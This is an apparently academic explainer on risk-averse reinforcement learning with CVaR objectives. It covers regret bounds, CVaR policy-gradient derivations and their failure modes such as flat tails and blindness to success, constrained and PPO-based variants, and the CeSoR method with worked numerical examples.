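Regret that grows more slowly than K means that the average gap to the best policy shrinks to zero.

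Wang and colleagues' algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, combines upper confidence bounds with value iteration on the state that records the remaining threshold b. It applies to tasks with finitely many states and actions. Each round has three steps:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities from the counts of all earlier transitions.
2. It runs the usual backward induction and threshold search on the estimated model, but subtracts a bonus from the expected shortfall at each step. The bonus is large for actions that the agent has rarely tried.
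3. It runs the resulting policy for one episode and adds the new transitions to the counts.

Subtracting the bonus makes unfamiliar actions look safer than they do in the data. If the agent chooses such an action, either the action is good or the new data correct the mistake. With high probability the estimated CVaR is never below C*, so the regret in an episode cannot exceed the amount by which the estimate is too optimistic.

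The simplest bonus is √(L/n), where n is the number of times the agent has taken this action in this state and L is a logarithmic factor. It does not depend on b, because the algorithm assumes that the reward distribution is known, and the reward determines how b changes. A sharper version uses Bernstein's inequality to give a smaller bonus where the variance of the next state's value is low.

The table shows how regret grows with the number of states S, actions A, steps per episode H and episodes K, for returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It leaves out constants, logarithms and terms that matter less as K grows.

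| Result | Condition | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for every algorithm | α below 1/2 | √(SAK/α) |
| CVaR-UCBVI, simple bonus | none on the returns | √(HSAK)/α |
| CVaR-UCBVI, Bernstein bonus | none on the returns | √(SAK)/α |
| CVaR-UCBVI, Bernstein bonus | continuous returns | √(SAK/α) |

The best earlier upper bound, from Bastani and colleagues in 2022, was √(S³AHK)/α.

### Why a smaller α costs more episodes

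Wang and colleagues prove the lower bound using a task with a single decision. One option returns 0 with probability α and 1 otherwise, so its worst fraction α is all zeros and its CVaR is 0. Another returns 0 slightly less often, with probability α − ε, and has a CVaR of ε/α. Telling the two apart takes on the order of α/ε² trials, or 1/(αg²), where g = ε/α is the gap in CVaR.

At α = 0.05, detecting a CVaR gap of 0.1 between two options means distinguishing a failure rate of 5% from one of 4.5%, which takes on the order of 2,000 trials. No algorithm can do it with fewer, because the options differ only in how often rare events occur. The full lower bound uses tasks where all the reward comes at the last step, so a long episode amounts to one choice among a very large number of options.

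The upper and lower bounds match if the return of every policy has a continuous distribution whose density stays above some positive minimum. With such a density, the threshold formula has a sharp peak at the VaR, so any threshold that nearly maximizes it is close to the VaR. The shortfall is then zero in all but about a fraction α of episodes, and its variance is of order α. Without the condition, the formula can be flat, as it is between 2 and 4 for policy A at α = 0.2, and the algorithm may choose a threshold far from the VaR. The proof then has to use a variance of order 1, which adds another factor of 1/√α to the upper bound.

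More data does not always fix this problem. If a return is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its median is 0 by the usual definition, but the median of an odd-sized sample is 1 half the time, however large the sample. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem for single-decision tasks, where their algorithm matches the lower bound for any rewards between 0 and 1. When they wrote, it was not known whether the same was possible for tasks with many steps.

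The condition excludes most textbook gridworlds because their returns take only finitely many values. For a task with 20 states, four actions and α = 0.05, reducing the average gap g to 0.1 takes on the order of SA/(αg²) = 160,000 episodes if the condition holds. The bound without the condition gives 3.2 million.

These figures ignore the constants. With them included, and with H = 10 and δ = 0.05, the leading term of the proven bound for continuous returns does not guarantee an average gap of 0.1 until about 200 billion episodes. The formulas are therefore useful for comparisons, such as the effect of halving α, but not for forecasting training time.

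Low regret limits only the total of the CVaR gaps across episodes, so it is a weaker form of safety than Wang and colleagues suggest when they describe it as guaranteeing safe exploration. An optimistic agent is designed to try actions whose dangers are still unknown, and its early episodes can go badly.

### Large state spaces and human comparisons

Counting visits doesn't help when an agent rarely sees the same state twice. Wang and colleagues believe their techniques are enough for tasks whose transitions are linear in known features. They expect richer models to be harder, because the proof requires an estimate that is optimistic in every state at once.

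*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies an agent that never sees a numerical reward. After each episode, a person says whether that episode or a fixed reference episode was better, and an adversary may flip up to C of these answers over K episodes. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and the agent has to learn the weights. Earlier work covered honest comparisons for both nested and static CVaR.

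The algorithm gives less weight to a comparison when its features point in a direction that the agent has little data about, since a false answer does the most damage there. It then plans optimistically for static CVaR. If the transition probabilities are known, the regret grows as

(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα)

again without constants and logarithms. The number of states does not appear. If the transitions are unknown, the agent must count visits after all, which adds a term that grows as (H/α)(SA + S√(AK)).

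Random noise introduces a factor of 1/√α, while false answers from an adversary introduce a factor of 1/α. At α = 0.05, these are about 4.5 and 20. The adversary's factor is larger because it can target the tail episodes, where the dual form allows a multiplier of up to 1/α, whereas random errors are spread over all episodes. In experiments with four kinds of attack, the weighted algorithm had lower regret than an unweighted version. The weighted algorithm must be given an upper limit on the number of false answers in advance.

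The constant κ may be the larger obstacle. It is the lowest slope, over all possible episodes, of the curve that maps a difference in return to the probability of a preference. For the usual logistic curve, 1/κ is about 4 if all episodes are about as good as the reference, about 22 if they differ from it by up to 3 units, and about 150 if they differ by up to 5. CVaR depends on how bad the disasters are, but almost everyone prefers an ordinary episode to a disaster, so that preference reveals little about how bad the disaster was.

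### What a user of neural networks can take from this

The regret bounds do not cover an agent that uses a neural network for its policy or values. They assume a planner that finds the best policy for the estimated model, whereas a network trained by gradient steps may stop at a much worse one. They also assume that S and A are finite and that the reward distribution is known (or, for Ni and Lai, linear in known features). The limit on how fast any algorithm can tell two similar tails apart still applies, because a larger task can contain the same hard cases. A small α therefore still requires many episodes with a network, but no theorem here gives a number that would be enough.

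The sample estimate, its variance and the confidence floors for a fixed policy do not depend on how the policy works internally. They therefore also hold for a network once its weights stop changing, provided that the episodes were not used to choose the policy. Suppose a designer trains ten networks, each with a 0.002 chance per episode of a failure that lowers the return by 1,000, tests each on 400 episodes and keeps the one with the highest estimated CVaR. The probability that at least one network shows no failure is more than 99%, and the designer will almost certainly choose such a network. Testing the chosen network on new episodes removes this selection effect, although 400 new episodes would still contain no failure 45% of the time.

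## How is the gradient of CVaR computed from sampled episodes?

When a neural network chooses the actions, researchers mostly use policy gradients: they run the policy, estimate how the objective would change with each of its weights θ, and move the weights a small step uphill. For the expected return, the gradient is

∇E[R] = E[Rψ], with ψ = ∇log π(a₁|s₁) + ∇log π(a₂|s₂) + …

where the summed score ψ is the direction in which changing the weights most increases the log-probability of the actions taken in the episode. The transition probabilities drop out because they do not depend on θ, so the agent can estimate the gradient by averaging Rψ over sampled episodes.

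Tamar, Glassner and Mannor derived a formula for estimating the gradient of CVaR from sampled episodes in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014). Gradient ascent with this formula is called CVaR policy gradient, or CVaR-PG.

### Differentiating the tail

Suppose the return has a density f that depends on θ, and let q be its VaR at level α. Then

CVaR = (1/α) ∫ z f(z) dz, over all returns z up to q

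Changing θ changes the density inside the tail and also moves the upper end of the tail. The derivative has one term for each effect:

∇CVaR = (1/α) [ ∫ z ∇f(z) dz + q f(q) ∇q ]

The second term is awkward because it needs the density at the quantile and the gradient of the quantile, and both are hard to estimate. But the tail always contains probability α, so the integral of f up to q cannot change:

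∫ ∇f(z) dz + f(q) ∇q = 0

Substituting this for f(q)∇q removes the awkward term and leaves

∇CVaR = (1/α) ∫ (z − q) ∇f(z) dz

Subtracting the quantile q from the return fully accounts for how q changes with θ. Episodes that enter or leave the tail after a small change in θ have returns very close to q, so they barely change the average shortfall below q.

Since ∇f = f ∇log f, the integral is an average over the tail. Tamar and colleagues use a multidimensional version of the same argument for whole episodes, where it gives

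∇CVaR_α(R) = E[(R − q)ψ | R ≤ q]

Luo and Delage note that the same gradient follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula. The formula reaches its maximum at y = q, where a small change in y has no first-order effect, so one can hold y fixed while differentiating with respect to θ.

In the ordinary policy gradient, one can subtract any constant from R because ψ averages to zero over all episodes. It does not generally average to zero over the tail, so here the constant has to be q. Tamar and colleagues show the effect of leaving q out, using normally distributed returns with mean θ and standard deviation 1, at α = 0.5. Raising θ by one raises every return by one, so the true gradient is 1. Without subtracting q, the tail average is about 1 − 0.8θ, which is −3 at θ = 5. Their appendix prints a plus sign, but the error is just as large. Nearly all returns are positive at θ = 5,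 so omitting q reinforces the worst half of the episodes.

### One update from ten episodes

With N sampled episodes, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/(αN)) Σ (Rᵢ − q̂)ψᵢ, over the episodes with Rᵢ ≤ q̂

where q̂ is the αN-th lowest return, rounding αN up if necessary. Suppose the ten returns of policy A are one batch and α = 0.2. Then αN = 2 and q̂ = 2. The table lists the number that multiplies each episode's ψ. For comparison, it includes the ordinary gradient with the batch mean of 5 subtracted, and the CVaR gradient with q̂ = 4, the other end of the gap between the second and third returns.

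| Return | Expected return | CVaR, q̂ = 2 | CVaR, q̂ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2.5 | −11 | −12 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 to 13 | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

With q̂ = 2, the second tail episode has weight zero because its return equals the quantile, and the episode that returned −20 determines the whole update. In every batch, the best episode in the tail gets no weight. A batch of 20 episodes at α = 0.05 has only one tail episode, so it gives no update. With 1,000 episodes, 49 can contribute.

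The weights are never positive, so CVaR-PG only makes the actions in bad episodes less likely. Other actions gain probability because probabilities must sum to one. CVaR-PG never directly reinforces an action that worked well, which causes blindness to success. If all returns in the tail are equal, even the worst episodes have weight zero.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) treats αN, the expected number of tail episodes, as the effective sample size. A smaller α leaves fewer episodes for estimating the gradient, though it doesn't necessarily make the true gradient smaller.

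### Assumptions, bias and convergence

The derivation assumes that returns are bounded and have a continuous distribution, that VaR and CVaR change smoothly with θ, and that the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities are bounded. A softmax policy, which turns a weighted sum of each action's features into a probability, meets the last condition if the features are bounded.

Many tasks have discrete returns, for which Tamar and colleagues suggest adding a tiny amount of smooth noise to the total reward, though they had no trouble without it in their experiment. The noise satisfies the theorem's assumptions but doesn't help much with a flat tail, because the weights Rᵢ − q̂ are then no larger than the noise.

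The estimate is biased because q̂ comes from the same batch as the returns. If the return's density is positive at the quantile, the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. The bound in the proof is proportional to the average error in q̂ divided by α, so it is weaker for small α.

Gradient ascent with this estimate converges with probability one to a local optimum of CVaR if the step sizes decline at a suitable rate and the batches keep growing. The batches can grow slowly: with a step size of 1/i at update i, (ln i)⁴ episodes per batch are enough, which is about 2,300 at the thousandth update and 36,000 at the millionth. This convergence result does not apply to a fixed batch size, because the bias never disappears.

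### The Tetris experiment

Tamar and colleagues tested the method on the standard 10-by-20 Tetris board. They changed the scoring so that clearing one, two, three or four lines at once earned 1, 4, 8 or 16 points, and they limited each game to 1,000 steps. A player could therefore take small, safe gains or build up the board for a larger one.

CVaR-PG and an ordinary policy gradient both started from the same partly trained softmax policy and ran until roughly converged. CVaR-PG used α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update. It reached a higher CVaR but a lower average score than the ordinary method, and it had fewer very low scores in 10,000 games with each final policy. The two sets of weights differed most on wells, the deep gaps between filled columns. The CVaR policy avoided creating wells, which can clear several lines at once when filled but make the stack higher while left open.

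They also ran the method at α = 0.01 with 200 games per update, so each tail contained two games and only one could have a non-zero weight. A version with importance sampling converged more than twice as fast. It made moves to low-value states more likely and corrected for this in the weights. Importance sampling of this kind needs a simulator whose transition probabilities the researchers can change.

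The experiment shows that training with this gradient can produce a recognisably cautious policy in a task with too many states to list in a table. But both methods started from a policy that already played reasonably well, so the experiment does not show that CVaR-PG can learn from scratch.

### Learning the threshold alongside the policy

Instead of computing q̂ afresh from each batch, the agent can keep a threshold y and improve it by gradient steps. The derivative of the threshold formula with respect to y is 1 − P(R ≤ y)/α, which gives the update

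y ← y + ζ(1 − p̂/α)

where p̂ is the fraction of sampled returns at or below y and ζ is a step size. In the batch of ten with α = 0.2, a threshold of 6 has four returns at or below it, so p̂ = 0.4 and y falls by ζ. At y = 1, p̂ = 0.1 and y rises by ζ/2. It stays put if it is at least 2 but below 4. The policy update is the same as before, with y in place of q̂.

The update works even with one episode at a time. At α = 0.05, the threshold y rises by ζ after an episode whose return is above y and falls by 19ζ after one whose return is at or below y. These changes cancel on average when 5% of returns are at or below y. Because each update starts from the previous y, the threshold carries information from earlier batches, which helps when each batch is small.

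The threshold y can lag behind the policy. If the policy improves quickly and y stays too low, no episodes fall below y, and the policy gets no CVaR gradient until y rises enough. The convergence proofs therefore assume that the policy's step size shrinks faster than the threshold's, so that y stays close to its converged value for the current policy.

### CVaR as a constraint

Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, use a learned threshold to maximise the mean return subject to a minimum CVaR. In terms of returns, with c as the minimum, they work with the Lagrangian

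L = E[R] + λ ( y − (1/α) E[(y − R)⁺] − c )

The multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of falling short of the constraint. The agent looks for a saddle point, where L is as high as possible in θ and y and as low as possible in λ. After each batch it makes three updates:

1. The threshold y moves towards the current policy's VaR. It has the largest step size.
2. The policy weights move along the gradient of the mean plus λ times the gradient of CVaR.
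3. The multiplier λ rises if the estimated CVaR is below c and falls if it is above. It has the smallest step size.

Suppose the designer requires a CVaR of at least −5 at α = 0.2 and the batch is again policy A's ten returns. The estimated CVaR is −9, so λ rises by four times its step size. At λ = 1 and y = 2, the worst episode has a weight of −2.5 − 11 = −13.5. The best episode has a weight of 0.8 from the mean, so good episodes still contribute to the gradient. For a fixed λ, this objective is the same as the mixture of mean and CVaR with w = λ/(1 + λ), but here the algorithm adjusts λ to meet the CVaR requirement.

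The multiplier must change slowly because its update is only informative if the policy has had time to respond to the multiplier's current value. The ratio of each slower step size to the faster ones must go to zero. Step sizes of i^(−0.6) for the threshold, i^(−0.8) for the policy and 1/i for the multiplier satisfy the conditions. After 10,000 updates, the multiplier's step size is then 40 times smaller than the threshold's. Tamar and colleagues criticise an earlier scheme of this kind for converging slowly, since the smallest step size limits its speed. Their own method has a single step size, but it maximises CVaR without a constraint.

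*Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (Prashanth, 2014) allows a constraint on the CVaR of a different quantity from the one the agent optimises. For example, a delivery robot could minimise its average travel time subject to a limit on the CVaR of damage. One of the paper's two algorithms updates all its variables after each episode, so at α = 0.05 about 19 of every 20 policy updates contain no CVaR gradient. The other uses batches that grow over time. The paper has no experiments, and its pseudocode contains an error. It multiplies the score by an average of many returns, but the gradient formula requires each episode's own return. Scores average to zero, so multiplying them by a nearly constant number removes most of the signal.

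Chow and Ghavamzadeh also developed actor-critic versions, in which a second function, the critic, estimates values so that the agent can update the policy at every step. The critic takes the remaining threshold as an input. They tested the algorithms on a buyer who either accepts the current price or pays to wait while it moves up or down at random. The table shows their costs converted to returns.

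| Algorithm | Mean return | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no constraint | −0.88 | −2.09 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR constraint | −1.11 | −1.76 |
| Actor-critic, no constraint | −1.20 | −2.65 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint, all updates at every step | −1.20 | −2.39 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint, y and λ updated once per episode | −1.22 | −2.39 |

The constraint improved CVaR in both families of algorithms. Even the constrained actor-critic agents had a worse CVaR than the unconstrained policy gradient agents, although the critic was meant to reduce noise. These results come from one small test problem with a linear critic, so they provide little evidence about neural networks.

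The proofs guarantee convergence only to a local saddle point, and only in the limit. For the actor-critic algorithms, they also assume a way of sampling states that differs from running the policy. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) extended the approach to limits on the probability of a bad outcome. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) gives a finite-time guarantee for a narrower case, its own stopping algorithm at a fixed risk level. The guarantee is that the algorithm reaches a point where the gradient is small, not that it finds the best policy.

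### Which action was to blame?

CVaR-PG multiplies the scores of all actions in an episode by the same number. If a robot drives well for 59 steps, makes a mistake at step 60 and crashes, the update discourages the 59 good actions as strongly as the mistake. The effects on harmless actions cancel out over many tail episodes, but they add a lot of noise when each batch contains only a few.

Ordinary policy gradient methods reduce this noise in two ways. They weight each action only by the rewards that come after it, because an action cannot affect earlier rewards. They also subtract the value function's estimate for the current state, which leaves the advantage, a measure of how much better the action turned out than expected. Mead and colleagues attribute the poor results of plain CVaR-PG partly to the fact that it does neither.

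They therefore built CVaR-PPO from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy gradient method that uses advantages and limits how far one update can change the policy. It works as follows:

1. Run the policy and keep only the worst fraction α of the episodes.
2. Fit the value function to these tail episodes alone.
3. Estimate the advantage of each action in them.
4. Make several passes over these episodes, raising the probability of actions with positive advantages and lowering it for the others. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, here 20%.

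Unlike CVaR-PG, this method can reinforce a good action in a bad episode. But it no longer follows the gradient of CVaR, since the derivation holds only with the quantile as the baseline within the tail. For policy A's batch, a value function fitted to the tail predicts −9 at the start. The first action in the worst episode, which returned −20, therefore has an advantage of about −11. The first action in the second-worst episode, which returned 2, has an advantage of about +11, so the update reinforces it.

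The bigger problem arises when all tail episodes share a mistake. Once the value function fits the tail well, the average advantage of that mistake is zero, so CVaR-PPO's update no longer discourages it. CVaR-PG still discourages it because its weights are negative or zero throughout the tail. CVaR-PPO therefore learns which tail episodes are better than others but learns little about how to stay out of the tail. This flaw should matter less early in training, while the value function is still inaccurate.

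CVaR-PPO still did better than CVaR-PG in some of Mead and colleagues' tests. In a maze where the shortest route passes a guard who may impose a large penalty, none of the six CVaR-PG runs learned to reach the goal. Of the six CVaR-PPO runs, two found the safe route, one took the risky route, and three never learned to reach the goal. So CVaR-PPO's advantage estimates and limited step size can help more than an exact gradient, but the method is unreliable.

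Engineers can also use PPO's clipping in the constrained problem. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) calls the direct policy update "fragile" in practice, because its estimates are noisy and one extreme return can cause a very large step when α is small. The method clips the policy update, including the part from the constraint, but updates the threshold and multiplier with their ordinary gradients.

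### What a Markov policy gives up

Most implementations use a Markov policy. In the coin example at α = 0.5, gradient ascent on such a policy ends at "always safe", with a CVaR of 3, although gambling only after a 0 would give 3.5.

Adding the reward so far to the policy's input removes this limit, and the gradient formula stays the same. Mead and colleagues do this. It makes the best policy available, but gradient ascent may still miss it. Suppose the agent gambles with probability p₀ after a 0 and p₄ after a 4. Its CVaR is then

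- 3 + 0.5p₀ − 1.5p₄ if p₀ is larger than p₄
- 3 − p₀ if p₀ is smaller than p₄

If p₀ starts larger, the gradient raises it and lowers p₄, and the agent reaches 3.5. If p₀ starts smaller, the gradient lowers it to zero and leaves p₄ unchanged, because no episode that begins with a 4 returns less than the quantile, which is 4. The agent then ends at 3. Even in a two-step task, then, converging to a local optimum can leave the agent no better off than the best Markov policy.

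Tamar and colleagues used a Markov policy for Tetris and considered its behaviour sensible, but they did not compare it with a history-dependent one. Luo and Delage also chose Markov policies, because they are simple and had done well in earlier experiments. They cite Lim and Malik's result that if some Markov policy is CVaR-optimal, its quantiles are enough to reconstruct an optimal history-dependent policy. In the coin example, no Markov policy is CVaR-optimal, and a designer usually cannot tell in advance whether a new task has one that is.

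## Why does CVaR policy gradient stall, and does sampling worse episodes help?

CVaR policy gradient (CVaR-PG) often learns slowly, and on some tasks stops learning altogether, because it discards a fraction 1 − α of its episodes, its gradient is zero when the lower tail of returns is flat, and good episodes never contribute to an update. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) analysed these problems in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* and proposed CeSoR, an algorithm that samples bad conditions more often to reduce the noise from discarding data. This sampling doesn't fix the zero gradient on a flat tail, so CeSoR also starts training at a risk level of 1 and gradually lowers it to α.

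### Lost data, flat tails and blindness to success

Discarding data slows learning. At α = 0.05, CVaR-PG must collect 20 times as many episodes as an ordinary policy gradient to use the same number in each update. The agent still learns if it can collect enough episodes.

Learning stops when all the episodes in the tail have the same return, because the weights R − q̂ are then all zero. Suppose a batch of ten contains three failures that return −32 and seven successes that return between 5 and 10. At α = 0.2, the quantile is −32, so both tail episodes have weight zero and the policy does not change. The true gradient is also zero, because if a small change in the policy cut the failure rate from 30% to 29%, the worst 20% of episodes would still all return −32. At α = 0.4, the quantile is 5, so each failure has a weight proportional to −37 and the update discourages the actions that led to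 it.

Blindness to success is harmful early in training, when, as Mead and colleagues point out, some high returns are probably due to better actions and not just luck. CVaR-PG can still steer the agent away from the worst episodes as long as the returns in the tail differ, and it may reach a good policy by elimination. If the tail is flat, it has no worse episodes to avoid and ignores the better ones, so it stalls.

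Any task with discrete rewards can produce a flat tail. This is especially likely early in training, because an agent that has not yet found the goal tends to get the same low score in every episode.

### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues designed a task in which all of this happens. The agent starts at a random point in the lower-left quarter of an 8-by-8 maze and receives 16 points for reaching a target. It loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32, and an episode lasts at most 160 steps. The shortest path crosses a guarded zone. In 20% of episodes, a guard there demands a payment drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32. A longer path avoids the guard.

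The payment averages 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points, less than the penalty for the long path's extra steps, so the short path has the higher mean return. But over the worst 5% of crossings the payment averages about 76 points, so the long path has the higher CVaR at α = 0.05. An agent that reaches neither the guard nor the target always gets −32.

| Agent | Mean return | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
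| CVaR-PG | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

CVaR-PG achieved a better CVaR than the ordinary policy gradient, but only by never reaching the target. At the start of training, about 70% of its episodes reached the target by the short path and about 10% by the long one. The updates discouraged the short path, which shifted its probability to other actions. By about the 15th batch, the agent took the long path in up to half of its episodes.

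None of these successful episodes was in the worst 5% of its batch, so no update reinforced the long path. From about the tenth update on, in most batches, every episode in the worst 5% returned −32 and the gradient was zero. In the 30th batch, as many as 90% of the episodes reached neither the guard nor the target.

The policy kept changing for a while after the gradient vanished because the researchers used Adam, an optimiser that carries over momentum from earlier gradients. This did not help, because those earlier gradients had pushed the agent towards these timid episodes. Starting from a policy already trained to maximise the mean return would not help either, because that policy takes the short path. Other methods can have the same problem. A distributional method, which learns the whole distribution of returns, also ended with a return of −32 in every test episode when trained for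 CVaR.

The limit on the maze's step penalties does not explain the failure. When the penalties stop at 32, doing nothing does have a better CVaR than taking the short path. But Mead and colleagues had removed the limit from the maze in which all their CVaR-PG runs failed. There, an agent that wanders until time runs out gets −161, while the short path has a CVaR of about −54.

### Why a larger batch does not help

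Greenberg and colleagues proved how unlikely an escape from a flat tail is. Suppose that the worst fraction β of a policy's returns are all equal and that β is larger than α. The probability that CVaR-PG escapes within n updates of N episodes each is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

To escape, the agent needs a batch whose estimated quantile lies above the flat part. This happens only if fewer than αN of its episodes come from the flat part, although the expected number is βN. For N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, that means fewer than 20 such episodes when the average is 100. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sample proportion is far from the true one, gives a probability of at most exp(−32), or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the escape fails, the gradient is zero and the policy stays the same, so the next batch has the same probability of escape. Over n = 1,000,000 updates,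 the probability of escaping at least once is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸.

The batch size N appears in the negative exponent, so a larger batch makes escape less likely. In a larger batch, the share of flat episodes tends to be closer to β, which makes the estimated quantile more accurate, and the gradient is zero when the quantile is accurate. With only 40 episodes per batch, the tail holds two episodes, and about one batch in 7,000 has fewer than two flat episodes. A small batch can therefore escape when its quantile estimate is wrong, but the resulting update is based on only one or two episodes.

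The theorem covers plain gradient steps, without momentum, from a policy that already has a flat tail wider than α. It does not establish how often training leads to such a policy. In the maze, training reached one within ten updates, and its flat tail was far wider than the one in the calculation.

### What sampling from the tail would gain

The lost data are easier to recover in principle. If a trainer could draw episodes only from the worst fraction α, each would be 1/α times as likely as under ordinary sampling, so it would need an importance weight of α to keep the average gradient unchanged. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the variance of the gradient estimate would then be at most α times its value under ordinary sampling, provided the estimated quantile is exact.

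To see why, let H be one episode's contribution to the estimate under ordinary sampling, which is zero outside the tail, and let g be the true gradient for one of the network's weights. The variance per episode is then

- E[H²] − g² under ordinary sampling
- αE[H²] − g² under tail sampling

The second expression is at most α times the first because g² is at least αg². For example, suppose α = 0.05 and H is 10 in half of the tail episodes and 30 in the other half. Then g is 1 and E[H²] is 25, so the variance under ordinary sampling is 24. Under tail sampling, each episode contributes 0.5 or 1.5, so the variance is 0.25. The variance falls by a factor of 96, more than the guaranteed 20, because the number of tail episodes in a batch no longer varies by chance.

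If the tail is flat, however, H is zero for every episode in it, and sampling the tail only produces more zeros. The trainer also cannot sample the tail directly, because an episode's return is unknown until the episode ends. However, the trainer can sometimes choose the conditions in which the episode takes place.

### How CeSoR chooses the conditions

CeSoR (cross-entropy soft risk) is based on the idea that returns vary with both the conditions the agent meets and the actions it takes. Training should include many bad conditions, but it should not limit updates to bad actions.

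The context, C, consists of the conditions the trainer can set. In the maze, these are whether a guard is present and how much the guard demands. The context follows a distribution D with parameters φ, whose original values φ₀ are a 0.2 probability that a guard is present and a mean payment of 32. The sampler observes the context but the agent does not. The sampler is not given the parameters' meanings, so it must learn from the returns which values are bad for the current policy.

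With the settings that the researchers used in most experiments, one update on a batch of 400 episodes has five steps:

1. Draw 80 contexts from the original distribution and 320 from the current, altered one. The episodes in the first group are the reference samples.
2. Give each reference sample a weight of 1 and each of the others the importance weight D_φ₀(C)/D_φ(C), clipped to between 1/5 and 5.
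3. Run the policy once in every context.
4. Refit φ to the contexts of the episodes with the lowest returns, using the weights. In the maze, the new parameters are weighted averages over these episodes.
5. Update the policy with the weighted CVaR-PG formula at the current risk level, taking the quantile from the reference samples alone.

The refit in step 4 is the cross-entropy method, a general technique for sampling rare events. It looks for the φ that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tail distribution and the sampling distribution. Here that is equivalent to minimising a cross-entropy, which gives the method its name.

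At α = 0.01, only about four of 400 ordinary episodes belong to the tail, too few for a reliable fit. The method therefore approaches the tail in stages, refitting φ to the worst 20% of the current sample, drawing new contexts, and repeating. Ideally, the worst 20% of the second sample corresponds to the worst 4% of the original distribution, and the worst 20% of the third corresponds to the worst 0.8%. Once the sample is far enough into the tail, the cut-off switches to the α-quantile of the reference samples, which keeps the sampler from going past the target tail. In a test without an agent, where the target was the lowest 10% of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the sample mean reached the tail's mean of 0.05 within two rounds.

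The reference samples matter because the tail changes as the agent learns. A driver that has learned to handle sudden braking may now be weakest when the car ahead changes lanes. If the sampler had stopped producing lane changes, that weakness would go undetected. The reference samples also give a rough estimate of the quantile under the original conditions. At α = 0.01, the estimate from 80 reference samples is the lowest return among them.

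Importance weights can become very large when the altered distribution makes some ordinary context rare. Suppose the sampler raises the probability of a guard from 0.2 to 0.9 and leaves the payments unchanged. An episode with a guard then has a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and one without a guard has a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8. Clipping the 8 to 5 limits the effect of any single episode but introduces a bias, because episodes with a guard now have 29% of the total weight of the altered samples instead of the correct 20%.

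### Lowering the risk level gradually

The "soft risk" part of CeSoR deals with the flat tail and with blindness to success. At update m out of M, the algorithm trains at the risk level

α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α)m/(0.8M))

In the maze, training runs for M = 250 updates with α = 0.05. The risk level α′ starts near 1, falls to about 0.53 at update 100 and 0.05 at update 200, and then stays there. While α′ is close to 1, the gradient uses nearly all episodes. A flat tail cannot cover all of them, so the gradient does not vanish and the agent can learn that reaching the target is better than not reaching it.

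The paper that introduced the straight-line schedule calls it a heuristic and leaves an adaptive version to future work. The schedule gives the agent limited time to get rid of its failures. If 30% of episodes still fail in the same way when α′ drops below 0.3, the gradient becomes zero again.

While α′ is above α, the updates follow the gradient of a different objective, but this bias ends when the schedule does. Greenberg and colleagues prove that CeSoR then keeps the convergence guarantee of Tamar and colleagues' method, as long as the altered distributions never exclude a context that was originally possible. Both guarantees assume continuous returns, so they don't apply to tasks with exactly flat tails, where the schedule is needed most.

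*Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) applies the same idea to supervised learning. It trains models for CVaR by starting with the mean loss and gradually sampling more of the difficult examples, because CVaR gradients from small batches have high variance. Difficult examples are easy to select from a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning someone must be able to create the difficult situations. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping*, which covers problems where an agent only decides when to stop, also lowers its risk level from 1 to the target to reduce blindness to success.

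### Why CeSoR needs both parts

In the maze, Greenberg and colleagues also trained the agent with each part of CeSoR switched off.

| Oversampling of bad contexts | Risk-level schedule | Behaviour learned in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Avoids the guard, never reaches the target |
| Yes | No | Same stall |
| No | Yes | Prefers the short path |
| Yes | Yes | Takes the long path |

Oversampling without the schedule fails because the successful episodes still don't enter the worst 5%. The schedule without oversampling fails because the early updates include the long path but maximise something close to the mean, which is higher for the short path. By the time the risk level is low enough to make the guard unattractive, the agent no longer tries the long path, so it cannot learn it.

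Greenberg and colleagues attribute the combination's success to the sampler keeping the agent risk-averse while the risk level is still high. But exact importance weights would cancel the oversampling on average, so the early updates would still favour the short path, only with less noise. Clipped weights cancel it only partly. In the example above, giving guards 29% of the weight instead of 20% raises the average payment from 6.4 to about 9.1 points. The trained agents' mean returns differ by only about 2 points between the two paths, so a bias of this size could be enough to change which path the agent chooses. If so, a user who removed the clipping might lose some of the method's benefit as well as numerical stability.

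Once the agent avoids the guard, the context no longer affects its return, and the sampler drifts back to the original distribution. This is harmless in the maze because the agent has finished learning by then.

### Driving behind an erratic leader

In the second experiment, the agent follows another car, the leader, for 30 seconds. It should stay close, keep to the lane and not collide. Every 1.5 seconds the leader randomly drives straight, accelerates, slows down, changes lane or, with probability 0.002, brakes hard. The agent acts twice a second and sees the leader's position after a 0.7-second delay. The context is the leader's sequence of 20 actions, and the sampler controls the probabilities of the five kinds of action.

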